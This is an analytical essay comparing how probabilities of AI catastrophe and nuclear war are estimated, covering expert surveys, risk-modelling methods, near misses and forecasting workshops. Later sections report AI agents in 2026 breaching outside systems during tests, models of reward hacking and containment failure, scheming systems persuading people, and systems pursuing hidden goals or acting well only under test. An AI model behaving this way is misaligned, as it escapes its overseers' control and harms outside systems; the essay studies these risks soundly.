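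The steps may not be independent either. If the three probabilities in the example are always either all high or all low, the average risk rises from 12.5 to about 37 percent. titotal gives a political example of wrongly assuming independence. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50 percent chance of surviving each of a series of stages. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that his reasoning had been wrong. The most likely explanation is that a candidate strong enough to get through the early stages is also likely to get through the later ones. Similarly, an AI system able to gain a lot of power might be unusually good at keeping it.

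Economists have used a similar chain with even less evidence behind it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability into four steps, for which nobody had yet collected expert estimates. Its values for the steps are rough guesses, loosely based on the p(doom) figures that well-known people have given. The chain can't support those figures, because they helped to determine the values. The paper uses the values as scenarios for studying economic growth and doesn't predict which scenario is right.

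### Judgement on its own

That leaves the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster still needs past cases or a theory, and that a subjective estimate only lets her avoid explaining how she used them. They add that a good record on other questions can't show that she is reliable on this one. That claim depends on how well anyone can measure forecasting skill.

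They also argue that even a forecaster with a good model must partly guess, because any model might be wrong and no model can supply the probability of its own failure. This is true, but it is also true of asteroid impacts, for which Narayanan and Kapoor accept the estimates. Presumably they do so because guesswork is a small part of an asteroid estimate but nearly all of an estimate for AI catastrophe.

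Alexander first defends subjective estimates as a more precise way to express judgments like "unlikely." Suppose a team of experts concludes that people are unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. Space agencies would plan differently for a 5 percent chance than for a 25 percent chance, but "unlikely" covers both. "Very unlikely" isn't much better, because it could describe a trip to Pluto or a trip to another galaxy.

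Critics often take a percentage as a claim to know a lot. Alexander replies that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

That seems right about what the number means, but a government also needs to ask how much new evidence could change it. Suppose the biased coin lands on one side 90 percent of the time, but we don't know which side. If it comes up heads once, the chance of heads on the next toss rises from 50 to 82 percent, while for the fair coin it stays at 50. A government that has time to wait would learn a lot from watching the biased coin and nothing from watching the fair one, so the same probability can support different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point, citing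 work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on how much confidence an estimate deserves. They think estimates of AI risk deserve little confidence because the evidence is thin and reasonable people disagree so widely.

Alexander's most disputed claim is that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50 percent chance. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode that answers his arguments one by one, calls this reasoning insane. Applied as a general rule, the reasoning has the same problem Wiblin found in 50/50 answers about nuclear war. Alexander doesn't rely on the rule, though. He argues that nobody knows that little, and that people who find 50 percent absurd show that they know something.

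He also thinks it is reasonable to cite Bengio's 20 percent in an argument. He compares it to citing climatologists' belief in global warming, since the listener learns that a well-informed person has weighed the arguments and what that person concluded. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because climatologists broadly agree and have published the measurements and models that convinced them. Well-informed people disagree so much about AI that one person's estimate is mainly evidence that the question is open.

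Forecasters have another reason to state numbers, which is that numbers expose mistakes. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1 percent chance that hackers will use AI to shut down a country's power grid, and says that if this happened she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. Her figures can't all be right:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

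Her figures imply a probability of one in 100,000 for this route alone, which is ten times her total. She has to raise the total or admit that the attack would worry her less than she said. If she had said only that the risk was negligible and that such an attack would be alarming, nobody would have noticed the inconsistency. This check doesn't require a reference class, but it doesn't show which figure she should change.

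Numbers can also summarise conflicting news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides in those weeks. But forecasters could follow the Russian troops gathering at the border, and they learned within weeks whether Russia would invade. People agree much less about what would count as a comparable warning sign for AI catastrophe.

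titotal objects to these numbers for a different reason, which concerns the way people produce them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same group some examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 30 million. The new wording had cut the estimate by a factor of 600,000.

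titotal puts this down to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. People who answer in percentages think of numbers from 1 to 100, while "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind. At least one of the two answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The people in the survey weren't specialists, and someone who has thought about AI for years would probably give a steadier answer. But a steady answer need not be an accurate one. titotal worries that an early guess by a prominent thinker can become the number that everyone else adjusts slightly.

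Modesty can also push estimates up. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to give the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano erupts within fifty years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent. That is about 700 times the best scientific estimate, which is about 1 in 14,000. Anyone who says 5 percent for AI catastrophe because a lower figure would sound overconfident may be making the same mistake. This doesn't show that 5 percent is wrong, since people may also have good reasons for it. And some biases push estimates down, such as the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present.

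### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that would hold even if a forecaster's guess turned out to be right. Unlike someone who publishes odds on a horse race, a government owes people an explanation, because they can't ignore its rules. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it owes more of an explanation when a rule imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is a ban on publishing AI models openly for anyone to download. The people and companies who would lose from it could fairly ask for a reason, and a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent would be a weak one.

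Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a number nobody can explain is not a good enough reason for coercion, which differs from the three objections to nuclear estimates. Their argument is strong against a law based on a survey average, but weaker against one based on a forecast that comes with its reasons, such as Carlsmith's, because a government could defend the reasons and treat the number as a summary of them. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence.

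The argument also has an awkward consequence when applied to nuclear weapons. Governments that rely on deterrence expose their citizens to a risk of nuclear war because they believe the risk is low and disarming would be worse. Reasonable people reject both beliefs. If the state has to justify restricting people, it seems it should also have to justify endangering them, so a government that allows a risky technology may owe its citizens an explanation as much as one that bans it.

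Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers can confuse policymakers as well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high for an optimist. In their account, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But Khan's number made it obvious that she and her critics meant different things by optimism, which words like "low" and "serious" would have hidden.

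Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice also depends on a judgement of probability. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked in the comments how they could know this if the uncertainty is as deep as they claim. Pelopidas and Egeland have the same difficulty when they say that some measures reduce the risk of nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is stronger when they recommend policies that would help across a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The reader replied that the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high, and a policy can meet one of these tests but fail the other.

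At the end of the essay, they concede that they largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. They object to the existing AI estimates because they find them unreliable and unjustified, which could change, though they don't expect it to. They don't object to forecasts that companies or researchers use privately, or to forecasts of milestones such as AI's score on a particular test. So they and Alexander disagree less than their titles suggest. Both sides accept that Bengio can have a degree of belief of 20 percent, but disagree about how much weight anyone else should give it.

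Since then, the two have focused more on what governments should do without such estimates. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that doing so won't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, they still hold that AI probabilities have no basis comparable to the actuarial data used in insurance. They want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty, monitor risks, and make society more resilient, for example by protecting democratic institutions. In World Bank conference slides with the same title, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. He says there is work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks, but "we're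 on track".

These are forecasts without numbers, and the policy depends on them. In the critical blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens summarises part of the argument as saying that drastic interventions will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. A government considering such an intervention would want to know how likely that is. It should follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice if it thinks this almost certain, but if it thinks the odds are even, the choice is much harder, and resilience may not be enough.

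### Borrowing methods from reactor engineers

Other researchers have tried to supply the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing, by adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes why the usual version doesn't fit. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts like these. The system may also fail in ways its designers never thought of, so assessing it is like assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

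Analysts of nuclear war have a similar problem predicting what leaders will do. But people have had thousands of years to learn how frightened leaders behave, while each new AI model may behave differently from the one before.

In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, an assessor works through a long list of an AI system's features: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, and its tools and access. She traces how each feature could lead to harm, working both forward from the system and backward from the harm. One path might run from skill at finding software flaws to a break-in, a power grid failure, and then deaths. She assigns each path one of six levels of severity, from minor to globally catastrophic, and a band of odds for its likelihood. The bands are deliberately wide because a precise figure for an unprecedented event would suggest more certainty than is justified.

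When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and look for paths that one of them has missed. They then choose the highest estimates they find reasonable, to avoid understating the risk. This makes the method useful for finding dangers that deserve attention, but the results are harder to interpret as probabilities. High estimates raise the total, overlooked paths lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

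Wisakanto and colleagues, like the National Academies on nuclear war, are wary of a single figure for a whole system because it hides the differences between kinds of risk. Their tool produces a report card with separate categories. They published a method and a spreadsheet in early user testing, but not yet a tested estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim to quantify AI risk. They begin with the harm that happens without AI and ask experts how much a given AI system would add. The experts first estimate alone, then discuss their reasons and estimate again, and the researchers combine the second estimates. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, which helps reduce overconfidence.

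The method works best when experts have a record to start from. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of computer fraud, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $50 million a year. If experts judge that a new AI system would raise the success rate to 7 percent, the system adds $20 million a year to the expected loss. The experts may be wrong about the 7 percent, but they based it on a known rate and can roughly check it against the next year's losses. They have no existing rate for loss of control.

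This may explain why most of the finished work concerns cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts and compares the main methods. One study applied Murray's method to cyberattacks. It used a standard catalogue of the steps that attackers take, and treated scores on two cybersecurity tests as evidence of what an AI system can do. Jackson's group has also proposed using networks of linked probabilities to judge whether a cyber threat has crossed a limit that a government has set.

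Even for cyberattacks, the workshop found serious gaps. Most models treat their steps as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Assuming independence can make an estimate much too low, and titotal suspects the same mistake in Silver's forecast. The connections are difficult to model properly because five inputs form ten pairs that might be linked, and ten inputs form forty-five. The models also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so Jackson and colleagues say many of them work as lower bounds.

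Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so some researchers have tried asking AI systems to play the role of experts. This is inexpensive but circular, because the systems giving the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that human experts, too, can be unreliable, because they may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure.

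Jackson and colleagues suggest building several imperfect models and seeing where they agree. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage and still rank precautions in the same order, which could be enough to choose between the precautions. Ratios had the same advantage over totals in the nuclear case. But as with the nuclear estimates, models may agree only because they share evidence, and several AI models could rely on the same two cybersecurity tests.

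### Loss of control

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report as saying that some experts considered loss of control of AI implausible within the next several years, while others considered it likely. Risk models have done little to narrow this disagreement because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, there is no catalogue of steps for loss of control like the one for cyberattacks, and no historical event resembles it closely enough to show whether a list of scenarios is complete.

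Some newer studies come closer to the subject by examining narrower risks. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) models incidents like the one in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The model is a chain of five steps that starts with a system gaming its test and ends with a failure to detect what it has done. Its probabilities are fixed inputs, so it shows how they combine but doesn't establish what they are. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports experts' estimates of how much more likely a person would be to make a decision that weakens human control if a scheming AI system were advising them. Such a decision could be one step towards losing control, but many more steps would have to follow.

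*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a score meant to warn of loss of control before it happens. Because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, the researchers tested the score on simulated scenarios in which a system might pursue hidden goals, undermine other systems, or join with them to get around restrictions. If systems with high scores misbehave more often in the simulations, the score is useful for comparing systems. But converting it into a probability of catastrophe would require knowing how often misbehaviour in a simulation leads to catastrophe outside it. The war games that Hellman wanted to use as evidence have the same limitation.

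None of these studies gives a probability that humanity permanently loses control of AI, partly because such an estimate is hard to check. An insurer can compare a model of flood losses with the floods that follow. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a model of AI catastrophe this way without waiting for the catastrophe that the model is supposed to help prevent. They propose partial checks, such as testing one component at a time or seeing whether the conclusions change when uncertain inputs do. A model could pass these checks and still be wrong, but nobody should rely on a model's overall estimate if small changes to the inputs alter it greatly.

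*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends another partial measure, estimating how often particular methods of controlling an AI system succeed. Researchers can repeat such tests many times, so the results would be closer to the failure rates of pumps than to Kennedy's odds. Hellman's proposal to study only the frequency of crises has the same appeal and a similar gap. Laboratory tests can measure how often a system escapes its restrictions, but not how often an escape would lead to people permanently losing control.

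## How much the historical record can show in each case

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the annual probability had been the same number *p* throughout, the chance of 81 such quiet years in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁸¹. A high *p* makes a run that long very unlikely, and statisticians often reject any value that gives the actual outcome less than a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036

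This gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3.6 percent a year. The starting date hardly matters. If the danger began only with the first Soviet test, in 1949, there have been 77 years without nuclear war, and the bound is 3.8 percent.

To get a single estimate instead of a bound, an analyst needs a starting belief. Laplace's rule, which the false-alarm model also used, starts with a tally of one war and one quiet year. After 81 more quiet years, the estimate is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent a year. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, starts with half a war and half a quiet year. With the same evidence, it gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6 percent a year, which is about half the Laplace estimate.

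Neither starting point is realistic, because both put the chance of war in the first year at 50 percent. Suppose someone thinks the annual probability lies between 0.001 and 10 percent, and spreads her belief evenly over those four orders of magnitude. After 81 years without nuclear war, her estimate is about 0.19 percent. Extending the range down to 0.0001 percent would lower the estimate to about 0.14 percent, and she cannot learn from the record how low the range should go.

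The table below shows why.

| Constant annual probability | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The chance of having had no nuclear war so far is 99 percent if the annual probability is 0.01 percent and 44 percent if it is 1 percent, so the record favours the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of little more than two. A person who began by thinking the higher rate ten times as likely as the lower would still think it more than four times as likely. Yet the chance of a nuclear war within a century is 63 percent at the higher rate and 1 percent at the lower. The record therefore limits how high a reasonable estimate can be, but choosing among low estimates is a matter of judgement.

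Even the upper limit applies only to the average risk. If the period had contained seven crises, each with a one-in-three chance of war (Kennedy's lower figure for Cuba), and no risk at other times, the probability that all seven would end peacefully would have been about 6 percent (2/3 to the power 7). This history just passes the 5 percent test, so the record can't rule out that the Cuban crisis was as dangerous as Kennedy thought, or that several others were too.

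The historical record is also less informative about the future if conditions have changed. Graves points out that there were five nuclear-armed states when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and nine after North Korea's first test in 2006, and he concludes that any model with a constant or declining risk is probably wrong. More states don't necessarily mean more risk, but the absence of nuclear war in the 1970s is weaker evidence about today's risk than the formula assumes.

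The record is also limited because only survivors can look back on it. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone counting the years without one would find an unbroken run, however high the risk had been. This matters little for nuclear use in general, since most uses would leave plenty of people to record them. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) says that some people would survive in every credible nuclear war scenario. If he is right, the years without nuclear war do count as evidence. The problem is more serious for AI catastrophe when the term means human extinction.

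### Luck and safeguards

Hellman rejects an annual risk of 10 percent because the chance of getting through the sixty years he counted would then have been less than one in 500. But McNamara thought the world had survived by luck, and Hellman concedes that if so, analysts might have to reconsider 10 percent. They would need very strong evidence to accept it, because 81 years without nuclear war are more than two thousand times as likely at an annual risk of 1 percent as at 10 percent. Only incidents in which a war almost started might provide that evidence.

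Other industries rely on such incidents. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, defines a near accident as a harmless event that could have caused harm under slightly different circumstances. Some near accidents are real warnings. Pilots reported to a confidential American system that they had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, although they were following at the prescribed distance. Their reports didn't reach the right officials, and several accidents happened before the regulator acted. Those accidents confirmed that the earlier incidents had been warnings. Scholars disagree about what nuclear near accidents mean, and there has been no nuclear war to confirm any of them as warnings.

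In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that people are overconfident in their ability to control nuclear weapons, and that this overconfidence is dangerous. He also challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), which he co-wrote, concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". It finds that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

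"Luck" here can mean either that the peaceful outcome was unlikely or that nobody controlled it. The first meaning is a claim about probability, which is hard to reconcile with Pelopidas's later view that nobody can measure the risk. A driver who falls asleep on an empty road and wakes up unharmed was lucky in the second sense, even if most drivers who do this come to no harm. Pelopidas's evidence supports the second meaning better. It is a good reason not to credit deterrence with every peaceful outcome, but it doesn't show that the odds of war were high.

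The political scientist Scott Sagan summarises his argument about the organisations that handle nuclear weapons in *Limits of safety* (1995), a conference paper with the same title as his book. He argues that these organisations are so complex that extra safety devices often add hidden ways for several things to fail at once, and that their parts are so tightly connected that one failure quickly causes others. He adds that the people involved have their own interests, which keep them from learning from accidents.

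One incident from the Cuban crisis illustrates the first two problems. On 25 October 1962, a guard at an American base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off an alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, which wrongly signalled that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official drove onto the runway to stop them from taking off. The alarm was a precaution against sabotage, and without it nobody in Wisconsin would have thought a war had started.

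Baum and colleagues cite a 2017 argument by Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. He thinks prudent leaders and working safeguards are enough to explain why the weapons stayed unused, without appealing to luck. The bear incident gives his view some support. Even if the pilots had taken off, they would have found no Soviet bombers, and several more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone attacked the Soviet Union.

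Sagan and Tertrais could both be right about this case, since a system can produce many incidents but few that escalate far. But the claim that no incident came close seems too strong for the Cuban crisis as a whole. American troops were ready to invade Cuba, and Washington did not know that Soviet forces there had tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy's decision not to invade prevented a clash, and he might have decided otherwise.

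### How one incident can raise or lower an estimate

Two days after the bear, an American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters left Alaska to escort it home. Hellman recounts that the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the crisis. He quotes Sagan's conclusion that the individual pilots' discipline was the only remaining control over these weapons. The Soviet fighters never reached the spy plane or its escort.

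Someone who learns about this for the first time has found a new way for a nuclear war to start, which is a reason to raise her estimate. She has also found another dangerous situation that ended without one, which is a reason to lower it. The two effects belong to different parts of the calculation:

annual probability = incidents per year × P(war, given an incident)

A newly discovered incident raises the first term and, because it ended peacefully, lowers the second. Suppose an analyst knows of *N* incidents in 81 years and uses Laplace's rule for the chance that an incident leads to war. Her estimate is

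*N*/81 × 1/(*N* + 2)

The estimate is about 1.0 percent a year with ten incidents and about 1.2 percent with sixty, the number that Baum and colleagues compiled. Six times as many near misses raise it by only a sixth. A long list of incidents is therefore not much evidence of danger in itself, because the danger passed each time.

Graves counts only two incidents, the Cuban crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. They were 21 years apart, and another 36 years had passed without a comparable incident when he wrote in 2019, so he estimates one such incident every 57 years. He judges that a repeat of either would have a roughly 30 to 60 percent chance of leading to war. Together these figures imply a probability of war of about 0.5 to 1.1 percent a year. Someone who agreed about the frequency but thought that only one such incident in a hundred would lead to war would get less than 0.02 percent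 a year.

A better estimate requires knowing how close each incident came to nuclear war. Gnoni, Marais and Saleh suggest that the further a sequence of events advances before something interrupts it, the more it counts as a near miss. By this test, some of the American warning records are reassuring. Operators held at least 300 Missile Display Conferences between 1977 and 1983, but only six went on to the next stage, the Threat Assessment Conference. If each later check screened out as large a share of alarms, a false alarm would very rarely have reached the president.

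Sagan's point about hidden connections is a reason not to simply multiply the safeguards' failure rates together. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both fail together one time in ten thousand. But if one in ten failures of the first has a cause that also disables the second, both fail together about one time in a thousand. The record of alarms that the first safeguard caught can't show whether the failures are independent, because the second safeguard never had to work in those cases.

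What an incident shows also depends on what stopped it from escalating. If an officer stopped it by following a sound procedure, that suggests the next one would end the same way. If he had to break the procedure, as Petrov did, the incident shows that the procedure was unsafe, though it may still be reassuring about people. Chatham House (2022) notes that human judgement has often averted incidents that began with "sloppy practices". If nine in ten officers would have done what Petrov did, human judgement is a fairly good safeguard, but if only one in ten would have, the world was lucky. Petrov's decision is evidence for the first possibility, because it was nine times as likely under the first as under the second.

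A surprising incident doesn't always call for a new estimate. Scouras observes that when Kennedy and Bundy gave their odds, neither knew how close the Soviet submarine had come to firing a nuclear torpedo. But both could have allowed for something like it, so it's unclear whether knowing about it would have changed either man's figure. An analyst who has already allowed for unknown dangers should raise her estimate only if the incidents that come to light are more frequent or more serious than she expected.

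Hindsight makes the record harder to interpret. *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, asks the reader to imagine that a tank has exploded after several near misses. Most people would call the near misses warnings, but they gave a reason to watch the tanks in particular only if tanks had more of them than other parts of the operation. Historians have a similar problem with the two weeks of crisis in October 1962. They have searched those weeks far more thoroughly than ordinary ones, so they can't easily tell how many of the mishaps were due to the crisis and how many would turn up in any fortnight.

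The near misses justify more concern than the years without nuclear war would on their own, because they show that war could start in ways the planners hadn't foreseen. They are much weaker evidence of how likely an incident is to lead to war, which is what Sagan and Tertrais disagree about.

### A much shorter record for AI

The same calculation puts almost no limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. ChatGPT, which made the technology widely known, came out in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe from then would give a 95 percent upper bound of about 53 percent a year, and Laplace's rule would give 17 percent. Bengio's 20 percent, if spread over more than a year or two, is far below both annual figures, so the record doesn't count against it.

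Even four years overstates the relevant record, because most forecasts of AI catastrophe concern systems much more capable than those of 2022. Years in which no system could have taken control are as uninformative about AI catastrophe as the years before 1945 are about nuclear war. Counting the billions of conversations people have had with AI systems, none of which ended in catastrophe, doesn't help, because those systems couldn't have caused one.

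Exposure also accumulates differently for AI, because the systems change faster than nuclear arsenals do. A missile that stood in its silo in 1985 may still be there, and a president still has only minutes to respond to a warning. AI developers replace their leading models within months, often with systems that have new abilities and can do more on their own. A year of safe operation is evidence about the model people used that year. How well that evidence applies to the next model depends on how similar the two are, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for this purpose.

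AI does have one advantage, because researchers can repeat the same laboratory tests on each new model and see whether failures are becoming more common. But the tests cover only the early steps towards a catastrophe, in conditions the researchers consider safe.

### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. Some people see these as the first near misses for an AI catastrophe. Unlike most of the nuclear cases, they involved an actual breach, so they were already smaller accidents. Whether they were also near misses depends on how far the breaches went.

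A plausible path to permanent loss of control might have five steps: an agent exceeds its instructions, gets into systems outside the test, escapes detection or resists attempts to stop it, acquires enough resources to do large-scale damage, and keeps those resources whatever people do. The disclosed incidents clearly reached the second step, and any that went undetected for a while reached part of the third. As far as the disclosures show, people could still stop the agents, so by Gnoni and colleagues' proposed test, the incidents were far from catastrophe.

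AI incidents can be evidence about the risk of catastrophe even if they fall far short of one. Concorde's burst tyres were also a long way from a crash, but an analyst could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the remaining steps. An analyst of AI has no comparable data, because no AI system has ever acquired and kept dangerous power against people's wishes.

Like the nuclear incidents, the breaches can support opposite conclusions. An optimist can say that people discovered them, that the damage was limited, and that developers will tighten their controls. A pessimist can say that the controls failed against systems much weaker than those to come. They disagree about whether safeguards will improve faster than the systems, which a few breaches in one year can't show.

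A count of the occasions when nothing happened would make the incidents more useful as precursors. Ten breaches in a thousand comparable tests would be alarming, but ten in a hundred million might not be. Without that count, a rise in reports could mean that agents are getting more dangerous, that companies are running more of them, or that companies have become more open. Tamuz similarly warns that because pilots report to the aviation reporting system voluntarily, a change in the number of reports does not reliably show whether flying has become more or less safe.

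Investigators would also have to establish why each agent did what it did and what stopped it. If an agent attacked the wrong computer while taking a test of hacking skill, the incident shows that the test was badly isolated. An agent that broke out to avoid being switched off would be much better evidence for the kind of catastrophe that forecasters describe. The incident is reassuring if the agent was stopped by a safeguard that would also work on a more capable system, but if it stopped because it lacked the ability or a reason to go further, the next model may not stop.

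Aviation is a partly useful model for collecting this information. According to Tamuz, the American system gives pilots limited immunity and removes names from their reports, because people disclose less when the information can be used to punish them. It also pools reports from the whole country, so analysts can notice patterns where a single airline would see only an isolated event. But nobody can use the pooled data to find and correct a problem at a particular airline. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, their reports would be harder to anonymize and the loss of detail would be more serious.

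Finally, the breaches would have to predict later harm. If models that break out more often in tests also cause more serious incidents when people use them, researchers would have evidence that the early steps are connected to the later ones. Until then, the incidents of 2026 are better described as an accident record for AI agents than as a near-miss record for catastrophe. They are strong evidence that agents don't always stay within their limits, but weak evidence for any particular probability of disaster.

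### Comparing the objections

The shortage of cases is one of five objections that people have made to both kinds of estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor press it hardest for AI, where both the shortage and the lack of a trusted theory are worse. Analysts of nuclear war disagree about deterrence, but they know what the weapons do and how a warning reaches a president. Analysts of AI don't know which abilities would let a system escape control, or how well today's methods will work on later systems.

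The objection from strategic actors is stronger for nuclear war than for AI catastrophe. Governments deliberately raise the risk, hide their intentions and issue threats to influence other people's estimates. AI companies may take risks to get ahead of one another, but they don't threaten to lose control of their systems to win concessions. The objection could become stronger for AI if systems learned to behave well only during tests, because the evidence would then come from systems that were themselves acting strategically.

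People who estimate the risk can also have motives besides accuracy. Scouras notes that those who set the Doomsday Clock, for example, may want to promote arms control or draw attention to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He also suspects that some activists and scientists talk about extinction because they think it strengthens the case for disarmament. Governments that rely on deterrence have an interest in playing down the risk, and they control the classified records.

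The company that builds an AI system often also tests it, decides what to disclose and employs people who give public estimates of the risk of catastrophe. It may want a low estimate to avoid regulation, or a high one to make its product seem powerful. These incentives don't show that a given estimate is wrong, but they make independent evidence more valuable, and there is less of it for AI than for nuclear war.

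| Objection to the estimates | Stronger for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable reference class | AI | Nuclear war has 81 years of exposure and several crises. The AI systems that forecasters fear don't exist yet. |
| No trusted theory | AI | The weapons and warning procedures are well understood, though leaders' choices are not. For AI, the technology itself is poorly understood too. |
| Strategic actors | Nuclear war | States manipulate the risk on purpose and conceal their intentions. AI developers mostly want their systems to stay under control. |
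| Changing conditions | AI | The number of nuclear-armed states has changed over decades. Leading AI models change within months. |
| Interested estimators | AI, slightly | Both fields have campaigners and secretive institutions, but AI companies produce much of the evidence about their own products. |

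## Whether forecasters' probabilities carry information

Eighty-one years without nuclear war is too short a period to show whether the annual risk is 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent, and the record for AI provides hardly any evidence. Forecasters who give narrower estimates than the record allows must be relying on something else, such as knowledge of how leaders behave or how AI systems work. If they have that knowledge, well-informed people should give fairly similar estimates for the same crisis, and people who have forecast well in the past should estimate the risk of catastrophe more accurately than people who haven't.

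### Twelve imaginary crises

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops that the Washington think tank held in 2024, partly to measure how far experts agree. Two years earlier, James Acton, who co-directs its nuclear policy program, had publicly doubted estimates of the probability of nuclear use. Thirty-six people took part in the workshops, including forecasters with good records, specialists in nuclear policy and in the countries concerned, and a few psychologists. One workshop dealt with a conflict between the United States and North Korea, and the other two with U.S. conflicts with Russia and China. Each group considered four crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. In one, North Korea fires missiles at a South Korean air base where the allies are building a storage site for American nuclear warheads.

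The participants estimated how likely each crisis was to climb a ladder with six rungs:

| Rung | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The crisis as described |
| 1 | Another 100 people have died |
| 2 | The adversary has put its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary has used a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States has used one |
| 5 | The adversary has used one against an American state |

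The forecasters had to give a probability for each of the five steps of escalation, and could add others for jumps that skipped steps, such as from an alert straight to an attack on an American state. They discussed how escalation might happen but didn't share their numbers, so that they wouldn't influence each other's estimates.

Modest differences at each step become enormous when multiplied. Someone who puts every step at 10 percent and ignores jumps gives an all-out war a probability of

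0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵

or 1 in 100,000. At 1 percent a step, the result is 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. The Carnegie Endowment argues that skilled forecasters can generally tell a 10 percent event from a 1 percent event, so these two totals would reflect a real difference of opinion.

The actual answers were much further apart. For one of the crises with China, the estimates of all-out war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis started again every second, one participant's figures implied an all-out war after eleven seconds on average, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Spread evenly over five steps, the first estimate is about 62 percent a step and the second about 1 in 15,000. The participants still disagreed by many orders of magnitude when Carnegie compared the 85th percentile with the 15th, which leaves out the extremes,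 so a few eccentric answers don't explain the disagreement.

The estimates varied so widely that Carnegie couldn't tell whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with Russia or China. It also found no relationship between people's area of expertise and their estimates.

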